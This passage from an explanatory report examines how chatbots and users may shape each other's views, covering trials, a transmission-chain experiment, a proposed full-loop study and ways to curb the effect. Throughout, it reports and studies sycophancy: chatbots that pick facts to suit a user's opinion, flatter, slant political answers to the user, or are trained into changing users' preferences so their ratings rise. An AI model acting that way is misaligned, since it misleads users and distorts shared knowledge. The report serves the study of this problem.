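The trial was open only to people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who relied on it most. In the 14-day group, 14% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% in the one-day group, whose members had much less money at stake. Uneven dropout can create a difference between groups that were alike at the start, though the estimates were similar when Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for it. They had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3, three times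 the size of the effect they found on loneliness. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than that plan implies, but effects that only just reach significance tend to be overestimated.

The trial's participants are suitable for testing the loop, but it measured social life, so it doesn't show whether two weeks without AI changes what people ask when they come back. A repeat could compare each person's first requests after the break with their requests from before it. It would need to use chat records rather than people's own reports. Two weeks after the trial ended, the 14-day group said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference.

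### The chain experiment

In a transmission chain, each participant learns from the one before and passes the result on. Li and colleagues, who used chains to study AI in creative writing, trace the method to Bartlett's experiments on how memories change in retelling. Chains are a fast way to study the loop, since several generations of learners can take part within days.

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people keep using a machine's idea after the machine is gone. Players made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each move. Always taking the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points. A better strategy, accepting three losses of 50 points to reach moves worth 400 each, could earn up to 2,650.

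The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the better strategy by practising. The other 1,155 players were human. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They copied that player's moves on four networks, then recorded their own moves on new ones. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

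| | Human-only populations | Populations that began with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 600 | 555 |
| Populations in which people used the better strategy in every later generation | 0 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Populations in which it appeared but did not last | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that began with machines, about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation could describe the strategy in writing. Three people coded these descriptions without knowing which kind of population each came from, and this avoids the labelling problem.

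The machines' influence lasted but weakened. People who could learn directly from them scored 405 points more than their counterparts in human-only populations, and three generations later the advantage was 229 points. If it shrank by the same factor each time, each generation kept 83% of the previous generation's advantage, which means the loop's gain was below 1. These figures average populations that kept the strategy with others that lost it.

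The machines took part only once and never learned from people, so the experiment covers the effect of machines on people but not the reverse. Researchers could complete the loop by training a new machine on one generation's moves and adding it to the next. Glickman and Sharot went through the loop only once with their face classifier.

Players could also see that the strategy worked, an advantage most chatbot habits lack. In the first generation of learners, nine out of ten people chose to learn from a machine, based only on the displayed scores. In a simulation that accompanied the experiment, the machines made no lasting difference when simulated players copied someone at random instead of the best scorer. A chatbot's habit of using a particular word or offering lists comes with no score, so it may need continued exposure to last, and it would be a mistake to apply the 83% to such habits.

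### A study of the full loop

A full study would combine the deactivation trial's everyday users with the chain's successive generations. It could test one feature, the suggestions that chatbots make at the end of a reply:

1. **Recruit communities.** Choose groups whose members talk mainly to each other, such as small firms, clubs or university departments. For two weeks, give everyone the same assistant, built on an open-weight model and set to make no suggestions, and record what they ask.
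2. **Randomise the suggestions.** For the next eight weeks, the assistant ends its replies with a suggestion in half of the communities. In the other half the model also writes one, but software deletes it before it reaches the user or the conversation's context.
3. **Record first requests.** Return everyone to the version without suggestions for two weeks. Record the message that opens each new conversation, along with people's ratings of the answers.
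4. **Train the successors.** Starting from the same model, train one successor on the final two weeks of data from communities that saw suggestions and another on the same period's data from those that didn't. Then shuffle participants between the two sets of data and train a second pair.
5. **Test new users.** Randomly assign people from outside the study to one of the four successors for several weeks, and compare the requests with which they open their later conversations.

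Several of these details help rule out other explanations. First requests matter because a later message may only be a "yes, please" to something the assistant offered. The deleted suggestions show what people would have asked for anyway. If 6% of first requests match a suggestion the person saw earlier, and 5% match one the software deleted, seeing the suggestions accounts for only one percentage point.

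The successors learn only from the final two weeks because the earlier conversations contain the suggestions. A successor trained on those could pick up the habit directly from the old model's text, without any change in human thinking. With the later data, any difference between the successors has to come through people. For example, if people who saw offers of shopping lists now ask for them more often, their successor may start to include lists in its recipes. A commercial developer would probably train on all the data, so this version would underestimate the loop's strength in practice.

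Shuffling breaks the link between each set of communities and the next. The researchers would randomly divide participants into two halves, each with equal numbers from both kinds of community, and keep every rating with its answer. If they shuffled the ratings instead, the resulting models would get worse, and new users might react to the drop in quality. The idea comes from the shuffled feedback in Törnberg and colleagues' simulation.

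The shuffled pair also shows how much two models differ by chance. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that their training experiments had no pair trained on the same mix of feedback, so some of the difference they measured may be training noise. If every successor also starts from the same model, any change has to come from the data and not from parameters drifting further with each round. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) does this over ten generations.

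The people in the last step need to be new to the study, but they can have used AI before, because random assignment spreads their past experience evenly across the four successors. Their first request can't depend on a successor they haven't used yet, so it serves as a baseline.

The study would also estimate loop gain. If suggestions shifted the original users' first requests by 0.10 standard deviations, and the two successors trained on unshuffled data then moved new users 0.03 apart in the same direction, the gain from one set of users to the next would be about 0.3.

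### How many people it would take

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group. For example, if people open an average of 20% of their conversations by asking for a plan, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people, an effect of 0.1 would raise the average to 21.5%.

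Randomising whole communities requires more people, because members of a community resemble each other and each extra one adds less information. The number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the size of a community and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between communities. With 50 members and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98.

| Effect | People per arm, assigned individually | People per arm, in communities of 50 | Communities per arm |
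|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,100 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,400 | 249 |

(An arm is one of the two sets of people under comparison. With only seven communities per arm, the formula is somewhat too optimistic.)

At the same correlation, a study of an effect of 0.1 needs at least 32 communities per arm, however many people each contains. This is a problem for a release that varies by country, since few companies could randomise the 64 countries needed for two arms.

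Some participants will also drop out. If a fifth do, as in the deactivation trial, the researchers have to recruit about 3,900 people per arm to end up with 3,100. Use of other chatbots increases the required sample even more. If participants have 30% of their conversations elsewhere and this weakens the effect from 0.1 to 0.07, the study needs twice as many people. The two weeks of records from before the trial would reduce the number needed, because people's habits are fairly stable. If those records predict half the variation in later requests, both between and within communities, the study needs roughly half as many people.

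The last step is the hardest to recruit enough users for. The researchers can assign new users individually, so they don't need to randomise communities, but the effect has been through the loop once and may have shrunk. With a gain of 0.5, an original shift of 0.1 becomes 0.05, and detecting it takes about 6,280 new users per successor. With a gain of 0.3, the shift becomes 0.03, and detecting it takes about 17,400.

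The study also needs many training runs of each kind of successor, just as it needs many communities, because everyone who uses the same model is exposed to the same quirks. If the particular run accounts for just 1% of the variation in new users' requests, the study needs at least 16 runs of each kind to detect an effect of 0.1, however many people use each model.

### Results that would count against the loop

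| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| First requests are equally common whether people saw the matching suggestions or the software deleted them | Suggestions don't change later requests, so this loop stops with the original users |
| First requests change, but the successors trained on unshuffled data differ no more than the shuffled pair | The change doesn't reach the next model |
| The successors differ, but new users make the same requests with both | The change reaches the model but goes no further |
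| New users shift in the same direction as the original users, and only with the unshuffled pair | The change has gone all the way round |
| New users shift in the opposite direction, and only with the unshuffled pair | The loop has a negative gain |

For each of the first three rows, the researchers would have to decide in advance on the smallest effect that matters and then show that the data rule it out. A result that isn't statistically significant wouldn't be enough. If they chose 0.1, an estimate of 0.01 with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.08 would count against the loop, but an interval from −0.05 to 0.20 would be inconclusive.

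Even a clear negative result would apply only to suggestions, over a couple of months, with this form of training. Flattery or political slant might spread further. But if an assistant can't change people's later requests by directly suggesting new ones, subtler influences would seem less likely to do so on a large scale. A positive result would show that the full loop can occur, but it wouldn't establish the gain for a commercial chatbot, whose developer mixes data from many sources and filters it.

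### Consent and privacy

Participants would have to agree specifically to having models trained on their conversations. Akbulut and colleagues told everyone at the end, including people who had left early, which version they had used and why, and let them ask for their data to be deleted permanently. A study that trains successor models has to give participants this explanation and choice before training starts, because nobody can simply delete one person's influence from a finished model. Participants also can't know in advance that the study is about suggestions, or they might watch for them. The researchers could tell them at the outset that assistants will differ, and explain the differences before the deadline for withdrawing.

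Removing names isn't enough to make a chat anonymous, since people describe their jobs, illnesses and families. Karnam and colleagues never collected the file with donors' profile details. They keep the conversations on secure servers and will delete them within three years of the project's end. They labelled the conversations with GPT-4o, whose maker already had them. Researchers running a new study could avoid sending the text to anyone by running the labelling model on their own computers. The extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built keeps browsing records on the user's computer and asks for permission to share a particular stretch of time only when that stretch becomes relevant.

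Randomising communities raises a problem that individual consent can't fully solve. An employer might agree to take part without every employee freely agreeing. Someone who refuses may still appear in a colleague's chats or pick up new habits from the people around them. Researchers could let individuals use an ordinary assistant without telling their employer, and remove passages about other people from the chats before training.

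The feature under test should be harmless. In a pilot for their study, Akbulut and colleagues found that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, and they changed its instructions for every group before the main trial. Shopping lists carry little risk of this kind. Researchers could not ethically assign people at random to a chatbot that encourages delusions and then train a successor on the results, so they will have to study the most harmful versions of the loop using existing records and what they learn from harmless habits.

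## What could developers and users do to weaken it?

Weakening any one link weakens the whole loop, because the loop's gain (the share of a shift that returns after one round) is the product of the shares that the links pass on. Suppose the gain is 0.5 and a reward for flattery pushes the model by 10 in every round, so the shift settles at 20. Halving the share that any one link passes on cuts the gain to 0.25 and the final shift to 13.3. Cutting a link would still leave a shift of 10 from the reward, so developers also have to find and remove the source of the push.

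### Changing what the model writes

**Several positions.** In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the agreeable chatbot found two facts about vaccines and reported the one that suited the user's stated view. There are two obvious ways to make it more even-handed, and they have very different effects on an undecided user who takes each fact at face value:

| What the chatbot reports each round | Chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of the false claim | What she usually ends up believing |
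|---|---|---|
| The fact that suits her view | About 15% | The truth |
| Both facts it found | Under 1% | The truth, and sooner |
| One fact for each side | None | Neither claim |

Reporting both facts removes the selection, and the risk falls to (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or 0.8%. If the chatbot always gives one fact for each side, the two cancel out and she never learns that vaccines are safe. Showing several positions therefore makes answers longer and helps only if they also convey how much evidence each position has.

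In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave each of 83 students one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5. One chatbot agreed with the student, one disagreed, and one offered an argument for each side. The topic was whether economic growth helps environmental protection.

| Chatbot | Students | Changed their stated position |
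|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 27 | 33% |
| Gave both sides | 29 | 31% |
| Disagreed | 27 | 59% |

The balanced chatbot changed no more minds than the agreeable one, though the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a large difference. The disagreeing chatbot changed more, with a p-value of about 0.03 against the balanced chatbot and 0.06 against the agreeable one. A third of the students whose chatbot only agreed with them still changed position, so some of the changes probably reflect loosely held opinions. The experiment can't show whether anyone's judgement improved, because the question has no agreed answer.

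The disagreeing chatbot had drawbacks. Students trusted it less, and when they then discussed the topic with a person who disagreed with them, they expressed agreement in 31% of exchanges, compared with 49% for students who had used the agreeable chatbot.

Developers could stop models from offering new tasks, while keeping the questions a model needs answered to finish the current one. In the donated ChatGPT histories, users often followed the model's suggestions. Beginners would lose the most from this change, because they may not know what else to ask for. The histories can't show whether it would alter people's later requests, because nobody randomly withheld the suggestions.

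**Less sycophancy.** On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), though fewer than the August model. Its scores on health questions also fell:

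| OpenAI test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The update doesn't show that reducing flattery causes errors. OpenAI also shortened the answers, by about 12% on the health questions, and a shorter answer has less room for a warning or an exception. It's also unclear whether the update reduced flattery, because OpenAI's release note didn't compare how flattering the two versions were.

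Dropping compliments may do little to weaken the loop. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes the problem as superfluous praise, such as "Excellent question!" at the start of a reply. A model could stop praising people and still select facts to suit them, as the chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation did.

A company that reduces sycophancy may also lose customers, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to a source that took their side. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of concealing features that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable in order to keep people on the platform, according to Tom's Guide.

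### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document that describes how they want their models to behave, and both documents address users' independence of thought. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

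Anthropic reasons that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore wants Claude to favour approaches that help people weigh evidence, and to avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". Claude may still give its opinion and call a claim false, and Anthropic considers it a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

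OpenAI is more concerned with the individual. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. In another of OpenAI's examples, reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them.

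OpenAI also has a rule that its models should be objective by default and not slant answers to suit the user. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses they would like it, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. In OpenAI's example, a user who once called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. A good answer gives the arguments of supporters and critics rather than silently adopting a Democratic slant.

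OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style rules so that models can adapt to each person's preferences, and it treats users' feedback as evidence of those preferences. If people have come to like a style because chatbots use it, this policy will reinforce that preference.

Anthropic says Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Timoneda's scripted conversations come close to testing OpenAI's rule, because the users revealed their politics through small talk. GPT adapted its position on abortion to every kind of user, which the rule forbids. But Timoneda didn't design the study to test compliance with either document, and his scripted users pressed for a direct answer, which is a harder test than a neutral question.

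A closer test would be to ask the same question in two chats, with a political remark earlier in only one of them, and have people compare the answers without knowing which chat each came from. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, OpenAI has set itself the standard that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

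### Changing what goes into training

**Balancing feedback.** Pooling feedback from the whole population stopped most of the political drift in Törnberg and colleagues' tests. A company whose users lean one way could approximate this by giving more weight to the smaller group's ratings. If it has 900 ratings from Democrats and 100 from Republicans, it could count each Republican rating nine times to give the two sides equal influence. The result would be only about as precise as one based on 360 equally weighted ratings, because half the total weight would come from 100 ratings. The company would also have to know or guess its users' politics, which would reduce their privacy.

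**Slower updating.** Retraining less often gives people more time to form views that the latest model hasn't influenced. This helps in Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' model of AI that averages people's beliefs, but only delays the outcome in the lock-in model. It also leaves outdated facts and known faults in use for longer. Developers might limit this problem by updating a model's factual knowledge quickly and its preference data slowly, though much text contains both facts and opinions.

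**Excluding AI text.** A model's habits can reach its successor through AI text in the training data, even if they never change how people think. Filtering out that text interrupts this path, but detectors miss some of it. If 35% of recent pages contain AI text, and a detector catches 72% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human pages, 13% of the pages that pass the filter will still contain AI text. With the 36% detection rate that Visokay and colleagues found for a set of other languages, the share would be 26%.

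A developer who filtered training data with the same study's detector set-up would also lose more than a quarter of human pages that mix English with another language, because the detector would mistake them for AI output. The next model would then learn less from people who write that way.

Developers could instead mark their models' output, for example by having the model choose words in a statistical pattern that software can recognise. This avoids guessing, but it works only for models whose developers take part, and heavy editing can remove the pattern. Neither method stops people from passing on a chatbot's habits in their own writing.

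### When a model can change what users want

Developers usually use ratings to measure how well a model satisfies people's preferences. If the model can also change those preferences, its ratings can rise without it becoming more useful.

Suppose a chatbot comments on students' essays. One version gives candid comments and another gives praise. At first the students want to improve, so they rate the candid version higher. But praise gradually makes them want reassurance instead:

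| Week | Rating of candid comments | Rating of praise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 28 | 30 |

(The figures are invented. Each version has its own group of students.)

Training for the highest total would favour praise, even though the students would have rejected it at the start. This can happen without anyone intending it if the training process rewards whatever raises later ratings, because changing the students' taste raises them.

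Training on immediate ratings avoids the problem in week 1, when candour wins by 7 to 6. It stops working once the students have changed, because the second group's ratings after week 2 favour praise. Immediate ratings are also biased towards pleasing answers, as the GPT-4o episode suggested.

A developer could instead judge both versions by the students' original taste. Praise would then score 6 every week, for a total of 24, and lose. But this freezes people's preferences and would count against a model that taught students to appreciate something they had disliked at first.

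Judging the results instead of the experience avoids some of this. Teachers who don't know which chatbot a student used could grade the finished essays. Their grades would be closer to what Hardt calls a stable signal, one the model doesn't influence, as long as their standards don't also drift towards AI writing. But grading takes time, and many conversations, such as those about a painful breakup, produce nothing to grade.

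### What users can do

Someone who writes down an answer before asking a chatbot can see afterwards whether the chatbot changed their answer. This doesn't prevent a gradual shift. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people answered before seeing the AI's verdict and still drifted towards its bias. No group saw the verdict first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first reduced the drift. To notice such a drift, people would need to keep their early answers and compare them with later ones.

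Users can probably weaken the loop by leaving their opinions out of their questions. A sycophantic chatbot can favour a user's opinion only if it can infer it. "How does caffeine affect health?" reveals less about the user's opinion than "Why is caffeine bad for you?" However, the answer may be less relevant to the user's worry, and a chatbot with a memory may already have a record of their opinion. A temporary chat avoids the memory, but the user has to supply any useful background again.

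**Asking for the opposing case.** The students who faced a disagreeing chatbot changed their positions most often, which suggests that hearing opposing arguments can make people reconsider. But Song and colleagues assigned the chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people ask for opposition themselves. Those who ask may already be open to changing their minds, or may treat the arguments as an exercise. They might also lose less trust in a chatbot that disagrees at their request.

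The habit could make people who start out right less accurate, since GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories when researchers had it argue for them. Asking how strong the evidence is for each side reduces that risk. Making the request in a new chat may also work better than arguing at length, since GPT-4o moved about halfway towards its opponents' positions in Jiang and colleagues' debates.

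**Checking outside sources.** An outside source helps most if it doesn't depend on the same AI, and search results no longer guarantee that. If 35% of recent pages contain AI text, there is a 73% chance that at least one of three randomly chosen recent pages does (1 − 0.65³). A page with AI text isn't necessarily wrong, but three pages that agree may not be independent confirmations. An official measurement, a document from before ChatGPT or a person with direct experience is better evidence.

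Checking everything would use up much of the time that AI saves. Checking makes more sense for questions about health, money or a serious accusation than for a recipe. It also works best early, as with the official journey time in the lock-in model's bus example.

### Would less accurate AI protect knowledge?

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of knowledge collapse leads to a more drastic proposal. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), which summarizes the research for policymakers, suggests suspending AI that gives personal advice until public knowledge has recovered past a tipping point, then permanently capping the advice's accuracy.

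Capping an AI's accuracy would mean worse advice for people who need it now. If a regulator capped an AI at 85% accuracy when it could reach 95%, every million answers would include 100,000 more errors. People would catch some of them, and the proposal relies on them making that effort. But a patient who missed one would bear the harm personally, while the benefit would be spread over everyone who later draws on the shared knowledge. During the moratorium, people would lose the advice altogether.

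A regulator would also struggle to set the cap. It would need to know how much general knowledge a community has, where the tipping point lies and how strongly people's effort responds to better advice. The model leaves little room for error. If only one country adopted the cap, its residents could use a foreign AI model.

The case for a cap also depends on AI advice teaching people nothing general. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves. That was a simple perceptual task, but if the same happens with medical or legal advice, a cap would remove some of the learning it was meant to protect.

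MIT also points to public forums, professional networks and open repositories, which preserve knowledge by pooling what people learn, without making anyone's advice worse. In medicine, requiring trainees to solve some cases without AI would be more targeted than making the AI worse for their patients.

### What counts as balance, and what counts as learning?

Making answers balanced requires someone to decide where the middle is. Suppose 40% of the public and 5% of specialists believe a claim. A chatbot could give the claim half the answer, to treat both sides alike, or 40%, to give everyone a say, or 5%, because specialists usually know the evidence better. Pooled feedback moves the middle to match the views of a company's users, so the same method would produce a different middle in the United States than in France.

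The right choice depends on the question. In OpenAI's Supreme Court example, the two sides disagree partly about who should hold power, and evidence alone can't settle that. The same two-sided format would mislead someone who asked whether vaccines cause autism. Anthropic allows its model to call claims false, which helps there, but someone still has to decide which questions the evidence has settled. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

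It is just as hard to say when influence is a problem. If the essay example involved explanations of grammar instead of praise, students might find them tedious and rate them 6 in week 1, then come to value them and rate them 9 by week 4. The ratings would be identical to those for praise, although most people would see learning in the grammar case and manipulation in the praise case. Any training rule based only on ratings has to treat the two cases alike.

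One way to tell good influence on users from bad is to ask whether it would work equally well if the content were false or useless. Praise can win over a student even when the essay is bad, while an explanation of grammar gives the student something to check against a textbook. Another way is to ask people whether they approve of a change in what they want once they know how it came about. This is less reliable, because a student who has come to want reassurance may sincerely approve of getting it.

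Asking people in advance doesn't fully solve this, since it gives their earlier wishes authority over their later ones. OpenAI considered a user who asks the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later requests a lava cake. It decided that the model should ask whether the user wants to make an exception, and order the cake if they do. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. A firmer rule would protect someone from a passing craving, but it would also hold them to a decision they might have good reasons to reverse.
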